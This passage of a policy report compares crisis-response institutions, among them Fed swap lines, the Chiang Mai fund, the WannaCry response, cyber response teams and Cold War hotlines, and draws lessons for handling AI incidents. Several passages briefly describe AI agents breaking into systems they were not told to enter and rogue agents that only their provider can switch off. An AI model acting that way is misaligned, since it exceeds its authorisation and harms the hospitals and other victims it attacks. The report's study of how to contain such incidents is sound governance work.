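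The adopted text contains none of these. States added a level above the existing alarm, although nearly all the criticism had been that there was no level below it. The new level, the "pandemic emergency", may help with the kind of inattention seen in February 2020, because it gives legal standing to "pandemic", the word that governments noticed, but it does not help a committee that is split over weak early evidence.

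More alert levels would also cause problems. In 2009, WHO's six-phase scale for influenza pandemics measured how widely a virus had spread. When WHO moved to the top phase that June, much of the public thought this meant the virus was unusually deadly, and WHO was then accused of exaggerating. Officials can also spend time arguing about the right level, and a low level gives a reluctant government an excuse to wait for a higher one. An intermediate alert would probably be worth having if each level came with specific tasks, such as ordering tests or checking hospital supplies, and the money to carry them out.

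## Central bank currency lines in financial crises

In March 2020, the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), lent $206 billion to four foreign central banks within about a week. It used swap lines, which are agreements between two central banks to exchange their currencies for a limited time. No nuclear safety or public health arrangement has moved help across borders on that scale so quickly. Much of this speed comes from the ability of a small group of institutions to act without anyone else's approval, which is also the source of most complaints about swap lines.

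### How a swap line works

Much of the world's trade and lending is in dollars, so banks outside the United States owe large sums in dollars. A bank in Frankfurt might finance ten-year dollar loans by borrowing dollars for a few weeks at a time. In a panic, lenders stop renewing the short loans. The European Central Bank (ECB) can create as many euros as it needs to help the bank, but it can't create dollars.

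Suppose the ECB wants $10 billion for 84 days when one euro costs $1.25. These figures are illustrative, but the steps follow the Council on Foreign Relations' *Central Bank Currency Swaps Tracker*.

1. The ECB gives the Fed €8 billion, and the Fed credits the ECB's account in New York with $10 billion.
2. The ECB lends the dollars to banks in the euro area, which pledge securities as collateral.
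3. After 84 days, the banks repay the ECB with interest.
4. The ECB returns the $10 billion, takes back its €8 billion at the original exchange rate, and pays the Fed interest. At 4 percent a year, the interest is about $93 million.

The interest rate is a market benchmark for overnight borrowing plus a fixed margin. The margin gives banks little reason to use the line in calm times, when they can borrow dollars more cheaply elsewhere.

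If the euro falls to $1.00 during the 84 days, the Fed loses nothing, because both exchanges use the same rate. If a bank in Frankfurt fails and its collateral doesn't cover the debt, the ECB takes the loss and still owes the Fed the full $10 billion. The Fed would lose money only if the ECB itself refused to pay after the euro had fallen, leaving the Fed with €8 billion worth only $8 billion.

This division of risk also saves time. The Fed contracts only with the foreign central bank (Federal Reserve, 2020), which decides who may borrow and against what collateral. The Fed therefore doesn't have to examine hundreds of foreign banks during a panic, because a central bank such as the ECB already knows them.

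### From two lines in 2007 to a permanent network

The Fed opened the first currency lines of the financial crisis with the ECB and the Swiss National Bank on 12 December 2007. European banks were so short of dollars that their borrowing was unsettling interest rates in the United States, and the Fed wanted to help without lending to them directly.

The lines stayed small until the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The next day, the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the Fed's interest rates, gave a subcommittee of a few senior members the power to open new swap lines and enlarge old ones. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the members agreed orally that the subcommittee could use this power for central banks in the Group of Ten, a club of rich economies, but that a line for any other central bank needed a vote of the full committee.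 On 18 September, the Fed more than tripled the amount of dollars it offered.

| Date | Change | Total on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2007 | Lines for the ECB and Switzerland | $24 billion |
| 18 September 2008 | Larger lines; Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada join | $247 billion |
| 24 September 2008 | Australia, Denmark, Norway and Sweden join | $277 billion |
| 29 September 2008 | The Fed enlarges most lines | $620 billion |
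| 13–14 October 2008 | The Fed lifts the limits for the ECB, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Japan | No fixed total |
| 28–29 October 2008 | New Zealand, Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea join | No fixed total |
| 1 February 2010 | All the lines expire | None |
| May 2010 | Lines with five central banks reopen as the Greek debt crisis spreads | No fixed total |
| 31 October 2013 | The Fed and the same five make their lines permanent | No fixed total |

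Foreign central banks owed the Fed $583 billion at the peak in December 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020).

The 2013 network links the Fed, the ECB and the central banks of Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Each of the 15 pairs of banks has a currency line, so the Fed could borrow yen or Swiss francs, but nearly all the lending has been in dollars.

### March 2020

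By the second week of March 2020, the pandemic had caused another rush for dollars. In the table below, the price cut comes from the Federal Reserve's *Coordinated Central Bank Action to Enhance the Provision of U.S. Dollar Liquidity* (2020), and the daily loans come from its *Coordinated central bank action to further enhance the provision of U.S. dollar* (2020). The Federal Reserve (2020) announced the nine additional lines separately.

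| Date (2020) | Step |
|---|---|
| Sunday 15 March, 5 pm in Washington | The six central banks cut the margin from 0.50 to 0.25 percentage points and agree to offer 84-day loans as well as 7-day ones |
| Thursday 19 March, 9 am | The Fed opens temporary lines of $60 billion each for Australia, Brazil, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea and Sweden, and $30 billion each for Denmark, New Zealand and Norway |
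| Friday 20 March, 10 am | The six agree to offer 7-day loans every day instead of once a week |
| Monday 23 March | Daily loans begin |
| Wednesday 25 March | The ECB and the central banks of Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have drawn $206 billion in a week |

The amount outstanding reached $439 billion on 29 April, according to Money, Banking and Financial Markets' *Central Bank to the World*, and peaked at roughly $450 billion a month later.

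There was hardly any notification delay, because central banks could see for themselves that the price of dollars was rising. The decision delay is harder to measure because the emergency had no clear start date, but it was probably about a week. The action delay was a few days on the standing lines and longer on the temporary ones. South Korea's central bank didn't hold its first auction of Fed dollars until 31 March, 12 days after the announcement, even though it had used a similar line in 2008.

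In *Central Bank Swap Lines* (2022), the economists Saleem Bahaj and Ricardo Reis used what banks pay for dollars to test whether the lending helped, since the amount lent doesn't prove that it did. A bank that can't borrow dollars directly can borrow another currency, such as euros, and exchange it for dollars in the market, agreeing to reverse the trade later. This normally costs about the same as borrowing dollars directly, but it becomes more expensive in a crisis. A swap line should cap the extra cost, because no bank will pay the market much more than its own central bank charges.

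Bahaj and Reis's main test used a change made on 30 November 2011, when the Fed and its five partner central banks cut the margin on swap-line dollars from 1 percentage point to half a point. They compared the extra cost of borrowing dollars through currency markets before and after the cut, for currencies whose central banks had a swap line and for those whose central banks didn't. The cost fell for the currencies with access relative to the others. This comparison removes anything that affected all currencies alike. It can't fully remove the effects of the euro crisis, since the ECB announced very large loans to euro-area banks a week later. But they got similar results from quite different comparisons, such as between days of the week when the line was open and days when it was closed.

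### Why the central banks were fast

The permanent contracts of 2013 helped, but the Fed had acted quickly before they existed. Between 12 and 14 September 2001, after the 11 September attacks, it opened lines for the ECB and the Bank of England, neither of which already had one, and enlarged Canada's. New Bagehot Project's *Swap Lines*, a case study from Yale, gives the amounts as $50 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion respectively. A signed contract therefore saves some days, as South Korea's experience also suggests, but central banks can respond within a week without one.

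Standing authority probably matters more. The Fed lends through swap lines under Section 14 of the Federal Reserve Act, which covers its everyday dealings in foreign currency. It doesn't have to declare an emergency, ask Congress for money or wait for a treaty. Only two institutions sign each contract, so no third delegation can delay it. The Fed's own committee can grant the mandate, the slowest step in the five-country example, in a single meeting, or the subcommittee can grant it if the committee has delegated the power.

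The money is also available immediately, because the Fed creates dollars by crediting an account. WHO, by contrast, could not spend the money pledged for Ebola until donors paid it.

The Fed also offers these lines out of self-interest. Banks outside the United States own trillions of dollars of US government bonds, and if they can't borrow dollars, they may sell the bonds in a hurry, which would push up US borrowing costs. Zawya's *World awaits new Fed Chair's vision on independence* reports that this is the usual justification for the lines. When the Fed lent to the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan, it was protecting its own economy and took very little credit risk.

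Swap lines lack one of the five features, a written trigger, because each partner with a standing line decides for itself when to draw. The margin discourages drawing too early, so nobody has to agree on a definition of an emergency. Exercises exist, although the Federal Reserve says little about them. Its *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) record that in April its staff reported on operational tests of the lines.

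Wilkinson and colleagues give a similar explanation for the speed of the wider response to the 2007–08 crisis. They credit emergency powers that bypassed the usual vetoes, but also two conditions that no designer can arrange: the crisis hurt all the major economies at the same time, and officials understood how it was spreading. Small-group designs for AI would be slower in an emergency that affects one power but not its rival.

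### The Chiang Mai Initiative

Asia has a much larger group with a fund agreed in advance, but no member has ever borrowed from it. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, the ten countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) joined China, Japan and South Korea in a network of swap agreements named after the Thai city of Chiang Mai. In 2010 they replaced the separate agreements with a single one worth $120 billion, according to the New Bagehot Project, and in 2012 they agreed to double it. South Korea's finance minister said at the time that a member might soon use it for the first time, according to GlobalCapital's *Asia flexes muscle with crisis fund boost*.

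AMRO, the Singapore office that monitors the members' economies and supports the fund, confirmed in a May policy paper that members had not activated the arrangement since 2010, including during COVID-19 (AMRO, 2026).

The conditions explain part of this. Each member has a borrowing limit, but it can use only 40 percent of that limit without a programme from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in difficulty in return for changes in economic policy. The share was 10 percent at first, according to SEACEN's *Regional Monetary and Financial Cooperation in Asia*, and rose to 40 percent in 2020. According to AMRO, a member can use this share only if it covers the member's total needs, so a country that needs more has to consider the IMF from the start.

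In March 2020 South Korea chose a Fed swap line over Chiang Mai, which shows how unattractive Chiang Mai's terms were. It could borrow up to $38.4 billion under Chiang Mai, but the share it could draw without an IMF programme was still 30 percent, or about $11.5 billion. The Fed offered it $60 billion with no such condition.

Stigma probably explains much of the rest. During the Asian crisis, Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea accepted IMF programmes with high interest rates and bank closures, and memories of that are still bitter. A request to Chiang Mai also shows investors that a government fears running out of foreign currency, which may lead them to withdraw their money faster. A central bank that draws on a Fed line during a worldwide shortage reveals much less, because everyone is short of dollars.

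AMRO gives a more favorable explanation, that the region has been resilient and members had other sources of money. That may well be true, and a credit line can be valuable even if nobody draws on it. AMRO also notes that European and Latin American funds offered special credit lines during the pandemic that nobody used, so the reluctance isn't unique to Asia. But South Korea and Singapore arranged access to dollars from the Fed in both 2008 and 2020.

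| | The Fed's standing lines | Chiang Mai Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a request | The two central banks, under a contract already in force | The members, by a two-thirds weighted vote |
| Conditions | Interest and collateral in the borrower's currency | An IMF programme for any need above 40 percent of the member's limit |
| Source of the money | The Fed creates it | Members pledge it from their reserves |
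| Size | No limit | $240 billion for all members together |
| Exercises | Operational tests | Test runs since 2013 |
| Use | Hundreds of billions of dollars in 2020 | None |

The test runs, which AMRO supports, show that exercises can reveal only so much. Officials can rehearse the forms and transfers every year, but in a rehearsal no finance minister has to decide whether asking for help will frighten investors.

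The members are now trying to make the fund faster. AMRO's *Updated Strategic Direction of the ASEAN+3 Finance Process* (2026) describes a new Rapid Financing Facility for sudden shocks from outside, such as pandemics and natural disasters. This may reduce the stigma, because needing help after an earthquake reflects less badly on a government than needing it after mismanaging a budget. The members also want to replace pledges with money paid in beforehand, which Macroscan's *ASEAN Financial Safety* explains would be held by a separate legal entity and available immediately. That should shorten the action delay, although a member would still have to ask for the money.

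### The price of a small group

The Fed has given crisis dollar lines to only 14 central banks since 2007. Four of them, those of Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea, counted as emerging markets in 2008. Mint's *Exorbitant privilege* reports that the Fed chose them by strict criteria and encouraged the countries it turned down to try elsewhere. In 2020 the Fed gave many of the other central banks an alternative, a facility that lends dollars against US government bonds. It helps countries with large holdings of these bonds, but not those that have already used them up.

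Some of the excluded countries borrow from China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, 17 countries have drawn on Chinese swap lines, 13 of them to shore up their reserves. Others would like to join the Fed's group partly for the prestige. The United Arab Emirates was discussing a line with Washington in 2026, and its trade minister described the five partners as an elite, according to the Greek news report *Fed* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026).

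It would be hard to open the lines to every country without slowing them down. The Fed can lend to the ECB without asking questions because it is almost certain that the ECB will repay. If it lent to a heavily indebted government, it would want to know how the money would be spent, and it would soon be doing the IMF's job at close to the IMF's pace. Wilkinson and colleagues note that poorer countries had little influence on the banking rules that followed the 2007–08 crisis, although the crisis had hit them too. I think this is the real unfairness, and at least as serious as their lack of access to dollars.

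Accountability is also weak. No electorate or treaty gave the Fed the task of looking after foreign banks. Wang (2026), in *The Federal Reserve as the World's Unofficial Central Bank*, describes the Fed as having quietly become the world's central bank in practice. After 2008, members of Congress accused it of bailing out foreign banks. The Fed can reply that it publishes the amounts and has taken little risk, but Congress learns of a new line at the same time as the public.

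Economists also worry about moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear the losses. If banks abroad expect cheap dollars in every crisis, they may borrow more short-term dollars between crises. Bahaj and Reis found that banks with access to the lines did buy more dollar bonds, which they count as a benefit because it brings investment to the United States. A sceptic could read the same result as evidence of moral hazard. The foreign central bank bears the losses on its own loans, so it has reason to watch its banks. The margin fell from 1 percentage point in 2011 to a quarter of a point in 2020, so it is now a weaker deterrent.

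### Doubts about the Fed in 2025 and 2026

Every partner central bank depends on the Fed for dollars, and since 2025 some foreign officials have feared that it might refuse to lend to them. In autumn 2025, the US Treasury gave Argentina a $20 billion swap line shortly before an election there, in support of a president close to Donald Trump. That line was separate from the Fed's network, but it showed that Washington was willing to use dollar lending for political ends.

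The Fed's own standing lines also depend on a yearly committee vote to renew them. The vote in April 2026 was unanimous. A few members suggested renewing the lines for longer than a year to support financial stability, according to Kitco's *US Fed officials propose prolonging dollar swap lines to underpin stability* (2026).

Kevin Warsh, Trump's pick for the next Fed chair, then made the partners more nervous. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked him whether the Fed could disagree with the Treasury about swap lines. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that he replied in writing that the Fed's independence is greatest in monetary policy, and that it would work with the administration and Congress in international finance. That answer might please those who find the Fed unaccountable. It might also mean that a second institution has to agree before the Fed lends, which would make decisions slower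 even if the Treasury always said yes.

Most of the policymakers who spoke to Zawya's reporters expected no big change. Warsh has one vote on the committee, he worked at the Fed during the 2008 crisis, and cutting off the dollars would hurt American markets too. *Central Bank Liquidity Swaps*, from Money, Banking and Financial Markets, discusses the harm to American markets in more detail and adds that ending the lines would undermine the dollar's role in world finance.

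In the summer of 2026, a dispute arose over the Fed's facility for lending against government bonds. On 31 July, the Treasury joined Japan in buying yen to support the currency. Two days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called on the Fed to raise the facility's limit of $60 billion per borrower, and Japan then said it planned to use the facility to pay for further purchases. Money, Banking and Financial Markets' *The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (2026) objects that a higher limit would give a foreign government short-term control over the size of the Fed's balance sheet. The Fed's partners had mainly feared that it would refuse to lend, but in this case the political pressure was to lend more. Both the pressure to lend and the possibility of refusal make it harder to predict what the Fed will do in a crisis.

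The partners can't do much to protect themselves. Brookings' *What are Federal Reserve swap lines?* discusses economist Robert McCauley's May 2025 proposal for 14 central banks to lend each other dollars from their reserves. This pool could cover a moderate dollar shortage. In a severe one, the lenders might have to raise cash by selling US government bonds, which could feed the kind of sell-off that the Fed's lines help prevent.

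## Cyberattacks and the networks of technical responders

On 12 May 2017, a security researcher in England stopped a cyberattack that reached about 100 countries in a day. Like the Fed in a dollar shortage, he could act without anyone else's approval, but he had no official role and didn't know for several hours he had succeeded. Computer security depends heavily on independent researchers like him and the response teams they work with. AI agents break into the same kinds of systems as human hackers, so these researchers and teams will often be the first outsiders to see an AI incident.

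### WannaCry, hour by hour

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a computer's files and demands payment to restore them. It was also a worm, so it copied itself from machine to machine without anyone clicking on anything. It got in through a flaw in Windows file sharing, using an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and hackers had leaked in April. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

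The hospital times below come from the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog on the attack's effects on the National Health Service (NHS) in England. Most of the other times come from MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), a blog post by the researcher, Marcus Hutchins. *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic* (2017), given to the US Congress, records when Hutchins's team at that security firm found the crucial piece of code.

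| British time, Friday 12 May | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 am | The worm starts to spread |
| Late morning | The first NHS trusts, which run the hospitals, report problems |
| 1.06 pm | NHS England's emergency team receives its first notification |
| About 2.30 pm | Hutchins comes home from lunch, sees the reports and soon obtains a copy of the worm |
| Between 3 pm and about 4 pm | He notices that the worm contacts an unregistered domain name, and registers it |
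| 4 pm | NHS England declares a major incident |
| 6.23 pm | Hutchins asks a colleague to check the code, and soon learns that the registration has stopped the worm |
| 6.45 pm | NHS England takes charge of the health service's response |

Each time WannaCry reached a new machine, it tried to connect to a web address with a long, meaningless name. If the connection failed, it encrypted the files and looked for more victims; otherwise, it shut itself down. Hutchins thinks the worm's creators meant this as a way to avoid study, because some test systems respond as if every address exists. By registering the name, he made every new copy of the worm shut down as if it were in a test system.

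Hutchins had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year, mainly to count infected machines and warn their owners. After he registered this one, his colleague at first reported, wrongly, that the registration had set off the encryption. Hutchins ran the worm again and nothing happened. He then blocked its connection to the domain and ran it once more, and it encrypted his test files.

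The National Audit Office places the registration in the evening, when its effect became known. By the researchers' timings, the worm stopped spreading at about the time NHS England declared a major incident, and more than two and a half hours before anyone had settled who was in charge. By then it had spread freely for about seven hours.

The usual figure of more than 200,000 computers is probably too low. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) estimates that the worm encrypted files on a few hundred thousand systems before the registration and then reached another two to three million without harming them. Neino's figure for the period before the registration was one to two million. The company's estimates differ because machines that share an internet address are hard to count.

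### The hospitals

The attack affected at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England and locked staff at 34 of them out of their devices. The National Audit Office found that others shut down their own systems as a precaution because they had not received central advice early enough. Five hospitals sent ambulances elsewhere. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, including at least 139 for patients with an urgent referral for possible cancer. Trusts reported no harm to patients.

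The health department had a response plan, but nobody had tested it locally. Trusts reported the attack to various bodies, including the police. Many trusts had lost their email, so staff used WhatsApp on their own phones, which by most accounts worked well.

The NHS had the warning it needed in time. NHS Digital, which ran the NHS's national computer systems, told trusts on 17 March and 28 April to install Microsoft's patch. It had inspected security at 88 trusts, all of which failed, but it had no power to make them fix anything. On the day of the attack, officials finally required trusts to confirm by midnight that they had installed the patch. By Sunday evening, 44 percent of family doctors' practices had done so.

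### Keeping the worm contained

Hutchins's domain had to stay online because the worm would have started encrypting files again without it. Attackers repeatedly flooded the domain with traffic. Some internet providers may also have blocked it for a time, which would have exposed machines on their networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped by making sure others didn't mistake Hutchins's servers for criminal ones.

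New versions of the worm appeared within days, and other researchers dealt with some of them in the same way. On 15 May, Check Point Research announced in *WannaCry* (2017) that it had registered the address one new version used and was seeing one connection a second.

Governments helped most by passing on information. Kryptos Logic shared its list of infected addresses with response teams around the world. The NCSC used the data to warn British victims, while the FBI and Shadowserver, a nonprofit that tracks infected machines, helped warn victims elsewhere. Neino called this the largest success of the response, though an incomplete one. On 8 and 9 June, the domain blocked the biggest attack of its first month, about 275,000 attempts at an American hospital, which probably never noticed.

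Registering the domain could not repair computers that WannaCry had already encrypted, as the NCSC pointed out in eWeek's *WannaCry Ransomware Kill Switch Triggered as Exploit Risk Remains*. The responders were also very lucky that WannaCry's creators had included the check and that Microsoft's patch already existed. Without the check and the patch, Neino told Congress, the response could have broken down completely. He said that during the attack nobody had communicated a clear course of action, and the media had focused on who was responsible.

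### Seven months to name the attacker

Within a few days, a researcher noticed that an early version of WannaCry shared an unusual piece of code with software from the Lazarus group, which others had linked to North Korea. Kryptos Logic found this interesting but inconclusive, because someone else could have copied the code.

The White House publicly blamed North Korea on 18 December, 220 days after the WannaCry attack (Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’ for the WannaCry Cyber* (2017)). Several American allies joined the accusation, which North Korea denied. Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, said officials had spent a long time reviewing classified material, according to eWeek. That is a reasonable explanation for the delay, since wrongly accusing a nuclear-armed state could be dangerous.

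The delay didn't affect containment, because the worm's code contained a kill switch that Hutchins could use without knowing who had written the worm. With a rogue AI agent, often only the company running the model can switch it off, so responders have to find out whose model it is before they can contain the agent, as in the Hugging Face case.

Wilkinson and colleagues credit the response to WannaCry with real reforms in Britain, such as a more centralised system for handling cyber crises. They also say the attack helped clarify which state conduct is unacceptable. But they find that it led to very little international governance, because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready. They think the informal response worked because the crisis was limited enough for experts to handle without top-level political negotiation.

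### How a request moves between countries

Suppose hackers attack a hospital in Brazil from a rented server in the Netherlands. Brazil can ask for help through technicians, the police or diplomats, and each can obtain something different.

Countries coordinate their technical response to cyberattacks through computer emergency response teams, groups of specialists who receive reports of attacks, warn others and help with repairs. The first opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a worm disabled thousands of computers. Most countries now have a national team. The teams' global association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), was founded in 1990 and has more than 700 member teams, including many at companies.

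Brazil's team looks up its Dutch counterpart and sends the server's address, the times of the attack and a sample of the malicious code. A colour label on the message shows how widely the Dutch team may share it. The Dutch team checks the report and forwards it to the company that owns the server. If staff are awake at each stage, this could take less than an hour. But FIRST can't compel anyone to reply, and a response team usually can't order a company to disconnect a customer.

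The system depends on trust between people who have often met. A team that wants to join FIRST needs existing members to vouch for it, which probably makes its messages more credible. But FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, so its directory is least useful between some of the states most likely to suspect each other.

The police route goes through the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty with about 80 parties. Article 35 requires each party to keep a contact point available at any hour. Brazil's contact point can ask the Dutch one to have the hosting company preserve its records, which the company must then keep for at least 60 days. If the records show that the traffic came through a third country, the Dutch authorities must quickly disclose enough data to identify the provider there, and Brazil can send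 that country a new request.

Preserving data is much faster than handing it over. To read most of the preserved records, Brazil needs mutual legal assistance, a formal procedure in which one country's authorities gather evidence for another's. In 2014, the committee that oversees the convention found that replies typically took six months to two years. A protocol that opened for signature in 2022 offers the states that join it a quicker procedure when someone's life or safety is in imminent danger. Brazilian police cannot give orders to a Dutch company under any of these procedures.

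Diplomats can use a United Nations directory, launched in May 2024, in which more than 100 states have named diplomatic or technical contacts. It is open to countries outside the Budapest Convention, such as China and Russia. Brazil's foreign ministry could use it to ask whether the Dutch government knows about the attack. The UN secretariat sends regular test messages and has begun to run exercises. These show whether a contact answers, but a government that answers has no duty to investigate or share anything.

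### The EU's cyber crisis plan

If the same hackers also attack hospitals in several EU countries, EU law requires each hospital to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours. The early warning must indicate whether other countries may be affected. National response teams then compare their findings through a permanent network.

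An incident counts as large-scale if it exceeds one country's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two countries. National crisis officials then work together through EU-CyCLONe, a network created in 2020. Technical teams explain what is happening in the computers, and the officials work out what it means for hospitals, borders and public services. The officials can propose measures to ministers, who can use the EU's general arrangements for political crises.

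The EU first wrote this plan in September 2017, four months after WannaCry, and its governments adopted a revised version in June 2025. The revision sets out who does what at each stage, from detection to recovery, and calls for regular exercises. The plan remains a recommendation, and EU-CyCLONe cannot give orders to a government or a company. National authorities, however, can issue binding instructions to many essential organisations, a power that NHS Digital lacked in 2017.

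The EU has also set aside €36 million over three years for a reserve of private security firms that can help a country during a serious incident. The reserve should shorten the action delay unless attackers hit so many countries at once that the firms run out of staff.

| Arrangement | What it may do | What it cannot order | Deadline or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| National response teams and FIRST | Warn, analyse, advise and help with repairs | A company to disconnect a customer, in most countries | No fixed deadline for a reply |
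| Budapest Convention contact points | Ask another party to preserve data and help an investigation | A foreign company to do anything directly | At least 60 days' preservation; typically 6 to 24 months for the data |
| UN directory | Connect diplomats and technicians | A reply, an investigation or any other action | Regular test messages |
| EU plan and EU-CyCLONe | Combine national assessments and prepare decisions for ministers | Measures by a government or company | 24-hour and 72-hour reports by affected organisations |

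### A quick fix and a slow recovery

A faulty software update, not an attack, caused the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent the update to the software that protects its customers' Windows computers. The update contained a rule that required 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. The software tried to read beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

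CrowdStrike released the update at 04.09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. This was less than one percent of all Windows computers, but many of the disabled machines belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

Most machines that were already stuck crashed before they could download the corrected version. Technicians had to start many of them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. For encrypted computers, technicians also needed a recovery key, which some organisations had stored on machines that were down as well. CrowdStrike reported on 25 July that 97 percent of affected systems were working again. Delta Air Lines alone had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

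International coordination could hardly have shortened the 78 minutes the company took to withdraw the update, because the company knew its own product and could act without asking anyone. Governments might have helped more with the recovery by sharing instructions and sending technicians to the hospitals that needed them most. A provider that withdraws a faulty AI model could face the same problem, because it can restore the earlier version for everyone within minutes but can't undo what the model's agents have already changed on customers' machines.

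### What could serve AI incidents as it stands

The contact lists are the easiest part to reuse, because the institutions already exist and companies only need to get into the habit of contacting them. For example, OpenAI could have reported the Medicare breach to the Australian Signals Directorate, which takes reports of cyberattacks at any hour, instead of emailing an inbox for public tips.

Response teams also don't need a special mandate to share the server addresses and stolen passwords that an AI agent uses, or details of the flaws it exploits. A hospital can block a malicious connection whether a person or a model is behind it.

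The Budapest contact points could have an AI company's logs preserved, since the convention covers stored computer data of any kind. But they assist with criminal matters, and the convention's offence of illegal access requires intent. If an agent breaks into a system that no person told it to enter, it may be unclear whether anyone has committed a crime. Police can investigate before they know, and probably would if a hospital had lost its records. They may be slower if an AI company has already admitted that its test went wrong.

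Neino also wanted a simple scale for the severity of cyberattacks, like the Richter scale for earthquakes, which could help in both fields. It might have helped directors who didn't understand the technical warnings. But nobody could have rated WannaCry reliably on its first day, since even weeks later, estimates of the number of affected machines differed by a factor of ten.

### What responders lack

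Access to evidence is the most obvious gap. Hutchins soon had a copy of WannaCry, and a researcher in any country could run the same file and see the same behaviour. Nobody outside the provider can copy a commercial AI model like this. The victim of an AI agent's attack sees the commands that arrive, but the agent's instructions and reasoning are in the provider's logs. If the provider is abroad and doesn't volunteer the logs, obtaining them through legal channels can take months.

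Responders also need to be able to interpret the logs they receive. Hutchins corrected his colleague's mistake by changing one condition and running the worm again. That test is much less reliable with an AI model, which may act differently on a second run or when it has other tools. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed that even specialists can make mistakes. A national response team may have excellent malware analysts but nobody who has studied a model's behaviour. The government institutes that test AI models have more of the right skills, but they mainly do research and evaluation rather than round-the-clock emergency response.

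Response teams also lack authority over AI providers. Anyone could have registered the domain that stopped WannaCry, but only the provider can suspend a commercial model or close an account on it, and response teams can only ask it to do so. The European Commission has power over providers under the AI Act, but that power is separate from the cyber crisis plan.

Many security professionals would object to letting response teams issue such orders themselves. They would argue that companies call these teams early because the teams don't punish them, and that a team with coercive powers would hear about fewer incidents. The objection has some force, since OpenAI's lawyers would presumably think harder before calling an office that could shut down the company's main product. Governments could instead give the power to a separate authority and have response teams supply the evidence. That would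 protect the teams' relations with companies, but it would add another hand-off during the emergency, and the authority would need its own staff on duty at night.

Whoever holds the power to suspend a model should also know which services depend on it. A government that orders the suspension of a model that hospitals and airlines use every hour could cause an outage like CrowdStrike's. Closing only the responsible account is much safer, but investigators can identify that account only from the logs.

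## Crisis hotlines and the US–China channel for AI incidents

Computer response teams warn each other quickly when they trust each other, but teams in rival states often lack that trust. A government that needs to warn a rival usually depends on a direct line between officials. The line can at most shorten the notification delay and clear up a misunderstanding, because it gives nobody the power to order anything. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the best-known one after a crisis in which a letter took nearly twelve hours to arrive. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create one for AI incidents.

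### From the Cuban missile crisis to the hotline

In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 26 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President John F. Kennedy a long letter that proposed a way to end the crisis. It reached the American embassy in Moscow at mid-morning Washington time. The embassy had to translate the letter, encrypt it and send it in sections, and the last section reached Washington after nine in the evening. Before Kennedy replied, Moscow radio broadcast a tougher message, which also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers couldn't tell whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or his colleagues had overruled him.

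Messages in the other direction were no faster. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that his staff encoded telegrams by hand and then rang Western Union, which sent a messenger on a bicycle to collect them. When Khrushchev accepted terms on 28 October, he had his answer read out on the radio to save time.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum on a direct link on 20 June 1963, less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the line was working 71 days later. The short memorandum made each government responsible for keeping its end of the line open and delivering messages promptly to its own leader. Its annex fixed the route of the cable, a backup radio circuit through Tangier and the equipment each side would supply. The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. Each side wrote in its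 own language, which avoided mistakes by interpreters under pressure and gave the leaders a little time to think.

The hotline was first used in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent President Lyndon Johnson a message. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, later recalled his surprise at learning that the line ended in the Pentagon, so somebody had to arrange a connection to the White House. Operators had tested the line every hour for nearly four years, but apparently nobody had practised making that connection.

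Johnson and Kosygin exchanged about 20 messages during the six days of the war. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and killed 34 of its crew. Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and told Kosygin over the hotline where they were going and why, so that Soviet forces in the area wouldn't think the United States was entering the war. A government whose company had lost control of an AI agent in a rival's networks would have to send a similar message. But the hotline didn't guarantee calm. On 10 June, Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop fighting.

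### Routine traffic at the risk reduction centres

In the early 1980s, the American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres where American and Soviet officers would manage crises together. On 15 September 1987, the two governments agreed to something much more limited. Each opened a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in its own capital the following spring and left crisis management to the hotline and diplomats. The centres are staffed around the clock and mostly exchange notices that treaties require, such as the planned date and area of a missile test. By early 2023, the United States and Russia had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under a single treaty, New START.

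Nearly all of these messages are routine, which is why they are useful. Staff can find a broken connection before an emergency. They know the forms and what a normal message looks like, so they notice an unusual one, and they can ask about a notice that doesn't arrive when expected. Routine traffic also removes the stigma of getting in touch. Investors see a request to the Chiang Mai fund as a sign that a government is frightened. Generals react similarly when the other side calls on a line reserved for emergencies, but a routine missile notice doesn't alarm them.

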